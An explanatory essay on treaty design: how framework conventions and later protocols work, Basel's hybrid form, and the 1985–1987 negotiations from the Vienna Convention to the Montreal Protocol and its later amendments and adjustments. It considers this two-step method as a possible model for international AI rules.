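# Framework Convention First, Binding Protocol Later: A Treaty Sequence Considered for AI

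## What a framework convention is and what a protocol adds

A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on goals, general duties and standing institutions, and leave the specific rules for later. The later agreements are usually called protocols, and each is a treaty that a state has to join separately. Diplomats have used this two-step method mainly for environmental problems. Its best-known success is protecting the ozone layer. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985 without agreeing to cut ozone-depleting chemicals, and two years later they wrote binding cuts into the Montreal Protocol. The climate convention of 1992 started the same way and has achieved much less. Some legal scholars now recommend the method for artificial intelligence (AI), where governments have issued many joint statements but few binding international rules. Whether it would work there depends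 largely on why states in the older cases took the second step or stopped after the first.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement by which states create legal rights and duties among themselves under international law. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a glossary from 1999, states use "convention", "agreement", "charter" and "protocol" without any precise system, and a treaty's title normally has no overriding legal effect.

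A state usually joins a large treaty in two steps, by signing it and later ratifying it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing shows that the state is willing to proceed but does not bind it to the treaty's rules. The state must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. Between signing and ratifying, the government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can still join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

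Even after ratifying a treaty, a state may have no obligations under it until the treaty enters into force. Most treaties with many members set a condition for this, typically a fixed number of ratifications. Some also require certain kinds of state to be among those that ratify. This condition, called a participation threshold, can keep a finished treaty from taking effect for decades. Once in force, the treaty binds only the states that have consented to it.

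A joint declaration normally creates no legal duties. Governments often choose the word when they only want to announce an aspiration, as they did with the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. But the word is weak evidence, because whether a document is binding depends on what the parties intended. Britain and China called their 1984 treaty on Hong Kong a Joint Declaration, and it was binding.

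### Three kinds of clause

International law has no official definition of a framework convention and no fixed model for one. In *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, the international lawyer Matz-Lück (2009) listed the features such treaties share. The parties state the objectives, accept broad commitments and set up a general system of governance, but leave detailed rules and specific targets to other agreements. Villalobos and Maas build on this account in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter on a possible AI treaty, and describe three kinds of clause that a framework convention normally contains.

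The clause on objectives sets the aim of the convention and of any later agreements under it, so whoever negotiates a protocol will work within that aim. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, a study of how environmental treaties develop, points out that when states conclude a framework, they define the problem in general terms and settle who may take part in the later bargaining.

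A framework convention also sets broad duties, typically obliging states to take "measures" or "steps", or to develop "policies and strategies", alone or together, towards the treaty's aims. Villalobos and Maas find such language in the ozone convention, the 1966 covenant on economic and social rights and the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution. These duties are minimums, usually with no upper limit, so an ambitious government may go well beyond them.

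The remaining clauses set up institutions to carry on the work. The most important is the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the member states, and a secretariat handles administration. The South Centre's *The Design of a UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2024) describes this side of a framework convention as "constitutive", a term it takes from a report by the UN Secretary-General. In this respect, the treaty is more like a constitution than a statute.

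Older treaties show why institutions matter. Gehring cites the "sleeping treaties" of nature protection, including a 1940 convention for the Americas and a 1968 convention for Africa, which were created without institutions of their own to develop or administer them. Negotiators cannot foresee everything in the first text when the science and economics of a problem keep changing, but a standing body lets them deliberately leave gaps and return to them later.

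A standing body can also settle the facts before the parties argue about cuts. Gehring's earlier article *International Environmental Regimes* describes how this happened with acid rain in Europe. Scandinavian governments blamed emissions from Britain, Germany and Poland for the damage to their lakes. As long as nobody could trace the pollution convincingly, the polluters could deny that cutting it would help. A joint monitoring programme then produced yearly tables of how much sulphur each country sent to each other country, using a method all had accepted. The numbers were imperfect because governments supplied their own emission data, which varied considerably in quality. But the parties stopped seriously disputing the model behind the tables, and negotiators could turn to reductions.

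The broad duties in a framework convention are legally binding on its parties as soon as it enters into force, even though they specify little. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for treaties and is separate from the Vienna ozone convention, has no special rules for framework conventions, and its parties recorded in it that the duty to keep treaties is universally recognised. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, also treated the climate framework convention as binding in an advisory opinion of July 2025. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) summarises the opinion as holding that the convention legally obliges every party to compile, update and publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions.

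Anyone can check whether a government has published an inventory. Compliance with a duty to "take measures" is harder to check. A state that does nothing breaches the duty, but one that does a little can plausibly claim to have complied, and other states will struggle to show otherwise. A more specific agreement can help mainly by making breaches easier to prove.

The word "framework" in a treaty's title does not prove that anyone plans a protocol. In 1995 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that works on human rights, opened for signature a Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities. The Council's *Explanatory Report* presents it as the first legally binding multilateral treaty devoted to national minorities in general. The Council explained that the drafters chose the framework form because situations differed so much from country to country. By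 "framework" they meant provisions that set objectives for governments to pursue and that are not directly applicable. That definition describes the kind of duties the treaty imposes and does not imply a second treaty. The Council's 2024 convention on AI also has "framework" in its title, and readers need to check its clauses to see whether a second step is planned.

### What a protocol adds

Here, a protocol is a separate binding treaty with specific obligations that carry out the general aims of a framework convention. States also use the word for a treaty that merely amends an older one, or that adds optional duties on the day they adopt the main text. *Number of, and priorities for, early protocols* (2024), a UN Secretariat briefing for governments planning a tax convention, sets out the usual rules. States must sign and ratify each protocol separately, and only parties to the convention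 may join. A state can therefore belong to the convention, attend its meetings and help shape the discussion without joining any protocol. If many states do this, each protocol ends up with its own membership and the regime loses its unity.

The argument for this approach is that governments can agree on duties more easily piece by piece. *From public health to international law*, an article written while governments were preparing the tobacco convention, examined eight subjects with this in mind, including taxes, smuggling and duty-free sales.

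According to the United Nations glossary, protocols based on a framework convention ensure a simpler and faster way of making treaties. Matz-Lück disagrees, arguing that conventions and protocols fall under the ordinary law of treaties and so are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. Both views have some merit. A protocol can be brief because the convention already provides the principles, the meetings and the secretariat. But every state still has to decide afresh, usually through its own legislature, whether to accept a burdensome rule.

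A convention and its protocols do not have to come one after the other. Under the 1976 convention on the Mediterranean Sea, as Gehring describes it, a state could ratify only if it accepted two specific protocols at the same time. UN tax negotiators are trying something similar. Their April 2025 roadmap, as reported by the tax news service RegFollower, set July 2027 as the date for finishing the convention together with two "early" protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes.

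Under the traditional alternative, the piecemeal approach, states negotiate a self-contained treaty on one part of a problem as it stands at the time, without creating a mechanism for further agreements. Such treaties tend to be narrower and more exact. Villalobos and Maas cite treaties on weapons of mass destruction, into which negotiators have often written stronger means of implementation. For instance, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons requires states without such weapons to accept safeguards, which are outside checks on their nuclear material.

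### The Basel Convention as a hybrid

A hybrid convention falls between these two forms. It is a framework that already contains specific binding rules on the points where states agree. The standard example is the Basel Convention of 1989, which covers shipments of hazardous waste between countries.

The negotiators wrote detailed rules on transport from the start. The Basel Convention's *Notification and Movement Documents* page sets out Article 6, which requires the exporting state to notify the authorities of every state concerned, in writing, of any proposed shipment, or to make the exporter do so. The importing state can then consent or refuse. SPREP, the environmental organisation of the Pacific island states, calls this system the cornerstone of the original treaty.

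The Basel Convention's negotiators could not settle liability in 1989, meaning who pays when a waste shipment poisons someone. Article 12 commits the parties only to cooperate on a protocol "as soon as practicable". According to the convention's *Convention text* page, a working group began on possible elements in 1989, negotiations opened in 1993, and the parties adopted the protocol on 10 December 1999. Its terms are specific. The exporter is strictly liable (without proof of fault) until the disposer takes possession of the waste, and the disposer is strictly liable after that. Both must carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Victims must bring a claim within ten years of the incident and within five years of when they knew or should have known of the damage.

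The protocol has never entered into force. It needs twenty parties and has twelve, according to the United Nations' *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation* record. Of the thirteen states that signed it, ten of them European, only Colombia has ratified it. The other eleven parties, seven in Africa and four in the Middle East, joined by accession, the latest in 2019. The protocol was meant to address the concerns of developing countries, which lacked the money and technology to deal with illegal dumping and spills. The European signatories, whose exporters would bear much of the cost, have not ratified it. Ratifying would also require national laws allowing courts to hear the claims, which is a lot to ask of a legislature, but that alone hardly explains a delay of a quarter of a century.

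In the Basel case, the part that states agreed on in 1989 became law, but the part they postponed did not. One case cannot establish a pattern, and in the ozone case the postponed part did become law. Still, Basel is a good reason to ask what the drafters of any framework have postponed.

### Loose first, or limits at once

States start with a framework convention mostly because a general text is easier to sign. States that would fight for years over numbers can agree on aims and a schedule of meetings, and more of them will join, since joining commits them to little. Scientists also gain time to find out what the controls should be. Gehring adds that a convention in force keeps reluctant governments under pressure, because other states and their own citizens confront them with new demands and findings at every round. The drawback is that a text that is easy to sign requires little, and some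 governments will treat its minimum as all they ever need to do. Villalobos and Maas report that Matz-Lück also expects a long wait for a protocol, since states that settle for a framework have usually done so because they are deadlocked on the substance. Gehring's history supports the point about deadlock: on air pollution, ozone and climate, governments adopted a bare framework after failing to agree on cuts. Some critics reject the method altogether, including Lawrence Susskind, a scholar of environmental negotiation, who called it "fundamentally flawed".

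States could agree on principles and institutions for AI now and on limits later, or they could negotiate limits at once. Villalobos and Maas see merit in waiting because nobody knows how far AI capabilities will go or which responses will work, and states find it very hard to amend a large treaty. A specific text written in a hurry could therefore lock in the wrong rules for decades. But they also warn that harm from AI may come sooner than harm from climate change, or be harder to repair, and that a gap like the ten years between the Basel Convention and its protocol would span many generations of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

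They themselves prefer a hybrid, with binding limits from the start wherever states already agree and protocols for the rest. That is sensible, but it leaves open the hard question of whether the governments of the leading developers would accept any limit on frontier AI today.

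## From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, 1985 to 1987

In the ozone talks, too, the governments with the biggest industries at first refused the proposed limits. The talks concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, solvents and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments did not agree on binding cuts until September 1987. For several years before that, they had negotiated the framework treaty and the cuts side by side, so it is hard to tell whether the treaty led to the cuts.

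### Talks under the UN Environment Programme

In 1977 the Governing Council, the group of states that directs the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), created a Co-ordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to assess the science. Industry associations sat on the committee beside governments because, as Gehring explains, only the producers could supply the production figures needed for the atmospheric models. In 1980 the Council recommended that heavy users make significant cuts in CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main CFCs, and that nobody add production capacity. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) records that the Council ordered work on a global framework convention in May 1981 and that a working group met for that purpose from January 1982 to January 1985, with experts from 50 states attending at least once.

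Finland, Norway and Sweden wrote the first draft of the convention. By 1983 they had also proposed an annex limiting CFCs, and in May 1984 the Council asked the group to finish the convention and continue drafting a separate protocol on CFC controls. Governments were therefore working on the protocol before they had adopted the convention.

The scientific case seemed to weaken as the talks began. In 1979 the Co-ordinating Committee estimated that CFC emissions at the rate at the time would eventually destroy 15% of the ozone. It lowered the figure to about 10% in 1980 and to between 5% and 10% in 1981, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1982)307* (1982). Nobody had yet published a measured loss. Until 1985, Gehring points out, governments had only a theory and a set of atmospheric models to rely on. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* page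 attributes the difficulty of the early negotiations to doubts about the science and about whether the technology to respond existed.

### Two drafts of one article

By January 1985 the working group had a draft protocol of thirteen articles, including ones on reporting, research, meetings and entry into force. The experts could not agree on Article II, which was supposed to contain the controls, so they sent two rival versions of it to the diplomatic conference in Vienna.

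One version came from the Toronto Group, made up of Canada, the United States, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Its members wanted to go after spray cans, where cheap alternatives already existed. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on the memoir of the American negotiator Richard Benedick, traces the idea to a 1983 proposal for a worldwide ban on non-essential aerosol uses. The 1985 text was looser and let each state pick one of four options:

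- cut CFC use in aerosols to 20% of its peak level within four years;
- ban all but essential aerosol uses within four years;
- cut aerosol use to 30% of the peak within four years and also freeze production capacity;
- cut total CFC use, for any purpose, to 80% of the peak within four years.

The European Community's version barred any increase in the capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12. It added a modest cut in aerosol use, to 30% below the 1976 level within two years.

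Each bloc was asking the rest of the world to do what it had already done at home, a position Benedick later summed up as "I've done this to protect the ozone layer, why don't you do the same?" Both nevertheless raised good objections to the other's plan. The American expert told the working group that the Community's cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it restrained anyone. The Community's expert answered that the Toronto plan was essentially a short-term ban on one product and left every other use free to grow.

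Both were right. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, told the same meeting that world production of the two main CFCs in 1983 was 21% below its 1974 peak. But since 1976 aerosol use had fallen by 51% while all other uses had risen by 56%, and in 1983 both were going up again. An aerosol ban would have done nothing about the growth in other uses. Stephen Seidel of the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated in 1986 that if every country could produce as much per head as the Community's cap allowed, and demand grew moderately, the world would lose 7% of its ozone by 2050 and 14% by 2075. Seidel worked for one of the parties, and his result depends on the growth assumed, but a ceiling well above current output would clearly not cut production for years.

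### What governments adopted in Vienna

Delegations from 36 states met in Vienna from 18 to 22 March 1985 and adopted the convention without a protocol. The convention (UNEP, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act*, 1985) obliges parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, to cooperate in research and observation, and to exchange information, including data on production and on substitutes. A party must adopt laws or policies limiting an activity only "should it be found" that the activity does harm or is likely to. The main articles don't mention CFCs, which an annex lists with methane, carbon dioxide and water among the substances that scientists thought might affect ozone.

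The conference also passed a resolution that was more consequential than the convention itself. It asked Tolba to convene a working group to continue work on the protocol and authorised him to call a diplomatic conference to adopt one, "if possible in 1987". It urged governments to sponsor a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and asked states to limit their own emissions in the meantime as far as practicable. The drafters did not want to wait for ratifications, so they provided for this work to begin before the convention entered into force.

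The resolution passed despite reservations from Japan and Spain. Japan put on record its view that governments should see the Co-ordinating Committee's results before deciding whether to continue with a protocol at all, and Spain insisted that the request to limit emissions concerned each country individually. In May 1985 UNEP's Governing Council adopted its own decision setting up the workshop and calling for a draft protocol in 1987. The European Community accepted the plan. Later that year, in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985), the European Commission told member governments to expect two workshop sessions in 1986, followed by a protocol.

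### The ozone hole and the workshops

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that a hole opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. A United Nations treaty handbook (2018) lists this among the discoveries that spurred the world to adopt both the convention and the Protocol. The paper came too late to influence the adoption of the convention, but it could have led to the Protocol.

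The workshop's steering committee met in September 1985 at the British environment department in London and in December at the European Commission in Brussels. The first session took place in Rome in May 1986, at Italy's invitation. The side that had resisted cuts in use therefore hosted three of the four meetings, which at least gave it a stake in the result. The Rome session did not go especially well, and a UNEP official complained afterwards that few governments had answered requests for data on their CFCs.

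The second session, in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986, changed the argument. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) summarises some thirty papers. John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency showed that 84% of any CFC-11 released in 1987 would still be in the atmosphere in 2000, and 56% in 2030. The world would have to cut emissions by 85% just to hold concentrations steady. Robert Watson, a British chemist then working at NASA, closed the session with an overview and explained that ozone responds only to the total amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere, whether it came from a spray can or a refrigerator. Once delegates accepted this, limiting the total made more sense as the main control than an aerosol ban or a cap on plant capacity.

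Several participants had shifted their positions somewhat since Vienna. Canada offered a plan to set a global emissions limit and divide it among countries by population and national income. Japan had doubted eighteen months earlier whether the talks should continue, but its expert, Ichiro Araki, now proposed a provisional cap on capacity for about five years, followed by a conference on what to do next. The Soviet expert disclosed his country's production capacity, about 60,000 tons a year. Ingrid Kökeritz of Sweden argued that the treaty should limit each country's net use, counting imports and excluding exports, and in the discussion someone suggested the clearer word "consumption", which the Protocol uses.

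Industry was also changing its position. Benedick said in closing the workshop that industrialists were now asking governments for clearer market signals, so that research into alternatives would pay. In the same month DuPont, the American company that made more CFCs than any other, publicly supported an international limit after years of arguing against regulation. It had commercial reasons to prefer a worldwide rule to an American one. A limit would raise the price of CFCs, making substitutes worth developing, and would also bind DuPont's European competitors. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had made a similar case to the companies that bought CFCs, arguing that they had the most to lose from sudden limits later.

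When formal negotiations opened in Geneva in December 1986, the US delegation went much further than it had in 1985. It proposed a freeze at about current levels, followed by scheduled reductions of as much as 95%.

### The bargain

UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records that the Community came to Geneva with a much smaller offer. It would accept a limit on production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly at 1986 levels, and a later review. Its representative asked the other delegations to move the next session from February to April 1987, because the Community's ministers would not settle their position until late March. Several objected that everyone had known the date since September 1985, and the session took place in February.

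Before the third session, in April, UNEP brought the leading ozone modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany. European and American delegates had left the February meeting with quite different predictions of ozone loss, and Tolba feared that some governments would use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. He had each group run its own model on the same nine scenarios, which ranged from mild limits to severe ones. The results mostly differed by less than each model's margin of error. They indicated that a true worldwide freeze on emissions of all fully halogenated CFCs (those containing no hydrogen) would hold ozone loss below 2% by 2050, but that controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 did not appear to be enough. Tolba told delegates that no one could still oppose regulation on the ground that scientists disagreed. Japan, which had not been invited to Würzburg, said its own expert would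 need to examine the findings carefully.

UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) shows how far apart the positions remained at the April session. Tolba wanted a freeze in 1990, then 20% cuts every two years to reach zero by 2000. The United States wanted step-by-step reductions until only uses without substitutes remained. The Community now accepted a freeze and one automatic 20% cut, with further cuts to depend on reviews every four years. Its representative argued that going further would be pointless if it drove important producers away. Switzerland proposed a 50% cut within five years. West Germany, a member of the Community, sounded less cautious than the Community's spokesman and said that its own laws would allow a partial or even a total ban.

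The April session did not close the gap. Tolba held informal consultations in Brussels on 29 and 30 June. According to a note in the UNEP text, he himself added figures to the draft that went to the final conference. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The agreed cut was 50%, well above the Community's April offer but well below the American request.

The controls apply to five CFCs and, more lightly, to three halons, bromine compounds that were common in fire extinguishers. The baseline in every case is the country's own 1986 level.

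| Start of the limit | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% of 1986 level | none |
| January 1992 | 100% | 100% of 1986 level |
| July 1993 | 80% | 100% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 100% |

The start dates of the CFC and halon freezes depend on when the Protocol entered into force, which was January 1989. The original text, reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), and the British foreign ministry's treaty series, FCDO (1990), starts the CFC freeze in the seventh month after entry into force and the halon freeze in the thirty-seventh. The later steps have fixed dates. An Australian assessment, *Chlorofluorocarbons and Halons that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1989), describes them as a 20% reduction by 1993 and a further 30% by 1998–99.

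The Protocol limits "calculated levels", which weight each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy, so a country can trade one CFC against another within its total. The limits cover both production and consumption, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Covering both settled a long quarrel over what to control. The Community had insisted that production was the only quantity a government could check easily, while Sweden and others had answered that countries which only imported CFCs were just as responsible for using them. Producers may exceed the 1986 level by up to 10%, but only to supply the basic needs of developing countries or to consolidate production between parties. Developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms a head each year may delay the controls for ten years.

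Environmental groups thought the result was weak. Doniger told the Los Angeles Times, in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, that it was "really only a half step". He was not exaggerating, given Hoffman's figure that an 85% cut was needed just to stop concentrations from rising. But the Protocol set dated limits on all uses, which neither 1985 version of Article II had come close to doing.

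### Did the convention cause the Protocol?

The Vienna Convention was not yet in force when the Montreal Protocol was adopted. In December 1986 it had seven of the twenty ratifications it needed, and it took effect on 22 September 1988, a year after Montreal. Its Conference of the Parties first met in Helsinki on 26–28 April 1989 (United Nations, 1989), when the Protocol had already been in force for nearly four months. The convention gives the Conference of the Parties the power to adopt protocols, but the Conference did not adopt this one. Gehring points out that UNEP ran the negotiations instead.

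The Protocol may even have led governments to ratify the convention. Twenty-one months after Vienna, few had taken the trouble to ratify a treaty that required so little of them. The Protocol gave governments that wanted to join it a reason to ratify the convention, since only parties to the convention could join.

The convention was not yet binding, so it could have influenced the Protocol only through its negotiation and signing. The talks did not need it as a mandate, because UNEP's Governing Council had already ordered work on a CFC protocol in May 1984, before the convention existed, and could have renewed the order without it. But the convention's broad statement of objectives did help widen the Protocol's scope to include halons, though the scientific evidence on halons surely counted for more. At Geneva in December 1986, delegates who wanted to keep halons out of the talks relied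 on the Council's decision, which mentioned only fully halogenated CFCs. About as many delegates replied that the convention and its protocols existed to protect the ozone layer, so any substance that damaged it was a proper subject.

The target date mattered more than the mandate. The wording "if possible in 1987" was weak, but officials planned backwards from that date and scheduled the meetings more than a year ahead. When the Community asked for a delay, the other delegations could point out that it had known the calendar since 1985. Without that calendar, Japan's preference for waiting until the science was settled might well have prevailed, because some scientific questions would always remain open.

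Shared science is a weaker argument for signing a convention first than it looks. The 1986 workshops and the Würzburg comparison did a great deal to bring the sides together, and the Vienna resolution had asked for a workshop. But the Co-ordinating Committee dated from 1977, and UNEP could have organised the rest without a convention. The argument from personal relations is weak for the same reason. Winfried Lang, the Austrian who presided over the Vienna conference, went on to chair the protocol talks, and Tolba spoke in January 1985 of a "well of mutual trust" among the negotiators. But they had built that trust over three years of drafting, and would have built it just as well by spending those years on a single treaty with controls in it.

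A better argument for the two-step method is that separating the convention from the protocol let governments sign what they agreed on and leave out the rest until they had better ideas, which they did within two years. At the January 1985 meeting, some experts wanted to adopt both texts together before it was too late. Had they insisted, Vienna would probably have produced either no treaty or one with a weak Article II, most likely a pick-and-choose arrangement that let each bloc keep its existing policy. The advantage of separating the texts depended on the delay being short and on a draft protocol already existing in 1985.

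Other explanations for the Protocol do not involve the convention, and the best known is the ozone hole. ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history, describes the Protocol as a response to it. Officials at the time were more careful, because scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. Watson advised the Leesburg workshop not to let the Antarctic findings influence the protocol until scientists had studied them for another year or two, and the Würzburg runs tested emission limits on ordinary models of the atmosphere. Still, Watson's advice suggests that participants were already thinking about the hole. UNEP's deputy director mentioned it when opening the Geneva session, and Argentina, whose southern tip lies close to Antarctica, said it was alarmed. The hole probably made inaction harder to defend in public but had little effect on the percentages, which came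 out of the bargaining between the United States and the Community.

Another explanation is that only a few countries made CFCs, so a handful of governments could settle the matter. One expert told the working group in January 1985 that the biggest producers had to agree and that smaller ones should not try to impose their views. The Community bargained as one party, which further reduced the number of parties that had to agree. This helps explain why a deal was possible but not its timing, because the same few producers had negotiated in 1985 and failed to agree.

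The development of substitutes fits the timing better. In 1985 Canada's expert told the working group that alternatives for aerosols cost less than CFCs, while those for refrigeration and foam were expensive, which is one reason the Toronto Group limited its proposal to spray cans. By late 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, was willing to accept a general limit, and the US government was asking for cuts of up to 95%. Most substitutes were still not on the market, but industry now expected regulation, which makes the effect of substitutes hard to separate from that of the convention. Companies had reason to expect a protocol partly because governments had announced in Vienna that they would negotiate one by 1987. If that expectation shaped their research plans, the convention contributed to the protocol. No document from 1986 proves that DuPont reasoned this way, and the prospect of US regulation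 would have had a similar effect.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler doubted that the Protocol had changed much. In a 1997 article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, they treated each country's CFC cuts as a voluntary contribution to something that benefits everyone, and compared emissions in 1986 and 1989 across about sixty countries. The pattern was consistent with states acting separately in their own interest, and many had already cut by more than the Protocol then required. If they are right, the treaty mostly recorded cuts that governments were prepared to make anyway, and its causes hardly matter.

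The study period opens a year before Montreal and closes two years after, so it cannot separate cuts that states would have made anyway from cuts they made because they had signed or because their companies expected limits. The world does not appear to have been giving up CFCs before 1986. Production of the two main types rose by about 7% in 1983, and participants at Leesburg remarked that releases were increasing substantially. Some countries were cutting on their own. Austria told the April 1987 session that it would voluntarily reduce its aerosol use by about another quarter within a year. But Austria made no CFCs, and cuts cost less for a country with no producers to protect.

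## How a protocol is adopted, brought into force and tightened

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in five CFCs. By the end of 1992, governments had turned that cut into a complete phase-out and extended the controls to dozens of other chemicals. They did this by repeatedly changing the protocol rather than writing a second one, under rules set partly in the Vienna Convention and partly in the protocol itself.

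### Who can adopt a protocol

Article 8 of the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) allows the Conference of the Parties to adopt a protocol at a meeting if the secretariat has sent the text to the parties at least six months ahead. The article does not specify who may propose a protocol or how many votes adoption requires.

Article 9, on amendments, is much more exact. Any party may propose an amendment. The parties must first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they may vote. Amending the convention takes three-quarters of the votes and amending a protocol takes two-thirds, not counting abstentions.

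The gap in Article 8 did no harm, because governments adopted the Montreal Protocol without the Conference and have not adopted another protocol since. But if the Conference had needed to adopt a protocol over objections, nobody could have been sure what majority was enough. Rules of procedure might have filled the gap, but Article 6 requires the Conference to adopt them by consensus, so any government that wanted a veto could have refused to agree to rules without one, as happened under the climate convention.

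Under Article 16 of the convention, only its parties may join a protocol, though a state may join both at once. Only a protocol's parties make decisions about it. This helps them act faster, because a state that stays out can attend meetings as an observer but cannot vote against stricter limits.

### The participation threshold

Unless a protocol provides otherwise, it enters into force 90 days after the eleventh ratification (Article 17 of the convention). Any eleven states are enough, so under this rule eleven countries that used almost no CFCs could have brought a CFC protocol into force.

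The Montreal negotiators replaced this default. Article 16 of the Protocol, in the Centre for International Law's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), set a starting date of 1 January 1989 if three conditions were met: at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified, they accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, and the convention was in force. Otherwise, the Protocol would start 90 days after the last condition was met. Countries with more than a third of consumption could therefore have blocked the Protocol by staying out, which reassured each big user that it would not be cutting alone. Governments met all three conditions in time.

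Other clauses discouraged states from waiting to join. A state that joins late must immediately meet all the limits that already apply to the founding parties (Article 17), though developing countries are allowed a delay. No state may join with reservations (exceptions for itself) (Article 18).

The 1987 text, reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), applied the final 50% limit automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Parties that wanted to stop the cut therefore had to win that vote, whereas the European Community had wanted later cuts to depend on reviews.

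### Amendments and adjustments

The parties can change the Protocol in two main ways, and the choice determines who has to obey the result.

Amendments follow Article 9 of the convention. After the meeting adopts an amendment, it binds only the governments that ratify it. By default, it takes effect among them when two-thirds of the Protocol's parties have ratified it, and for each later state 90 days after that state ratifies. With today's 198 parties, two-thirds is 132. But Article 9 lets a protocol set a different number, and the parties have done so. The first amendment, from 1990, needed only twenty ratifications. A low number brings the new rules into force sooner, but leaves some states under the old version while others are under the new one.

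Article 2(9) of the Protocol lets the parties adjust the size and timing of limits on chemicals that the Protocol already controls, or the weights it assigns to them. Proposals go to the parties six months before the meeting that will decide on them. The decision binds every party, including any that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after the United Nations, as depositary, circulates it. No parliament has to approve it. A government that rejects an adjustment can only leave the Protocol, which Article 19 permits after four years under the first controls and with a year's notice. States that joined the Protocol therefore consented in advance to limits that had not yet been set.

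Governments argued about how to vote on adjustments. The 1987 text required consensus if possible and otherwise a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, provided that they represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Even a few countries could therefore block any adjustment if together they consumed more than half, as industrial countries did in 1987.

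UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of the developing countries voting and of the other parties voting, in addition to the two-thirds majority. Suppose 150 parties vote, 100 of them developing countries and 50 industrial ones. An adjustment then needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from industrial ones. It would fail if 25 industrial countries opposed it, even with the other 125 in favour. The European Union can cast one vote for each member state that is a party, at present 27, so it could block such a proposal by itself. The change gave developing countries a veto as a group and removed the veto that heavy users had held through their share of consumption.

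Annexes on scientific, technical and administrative matters follow a simpler procedure. Under Article 10 of the convention, a new annex binds every party that does not object in writing within six months. In 1991 the parties used this procedure to list products containing CFCs or halons, such as refrigerators and fire extinguishers, whose import from non-parties they wanted to ban.

### London, Copenhagen and Kigali

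The second meeting of the parties, in London in June 1990, used both main routes, adjustment and amendment. The adjustment replaced the 50% limit on the original CFCs with a full phase-out by 2000. The amendment added ten more CFCs, the solvent methyl chloroform, and carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for making CFCs. It also created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra costs that developing countries incur in complying.

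The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment was due to enter into force on 1 January 1992 if twenty parties had ratified it. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) approved it for the Community less than three weeks before that date and urged the member states to finish their own procedures as quickly as possible. The amendment did not enter into force until August 1992.

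In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties adjusted the dates again. Industrial countries would stop making and using halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that these adjustments bound all parties from 22 September 1993. A separate amendment extended the protocol to methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops, and to two families of chemicals, HBFCs and HCFCs.

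The parties controlled HCFCs first by amendment and then by adjustment. Manufacturers were adopting HCFCs as a milder substitute for CFCs, and in London the parties only listed them as "transitional substances" and required countries to report how much they made and traded. The Copenhagen amendment set limits, which the parties could then tighten by adjustment. In December 1995 they lowered an allowance in the formula for the HCFC cap by replacing the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight", as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows. The change bound all parties from 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). In 2007 another adjustment brought the end of HCFCs in developing countries forward from 2040 to 2030. This put a heavy new burden on well over a hundred governments, none of which had to ratify it.

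Adjustments are quick, but an adjustment to the HCFC rules means little to a state that has not completed the slower step of accepting the amendment that introduced those rules.

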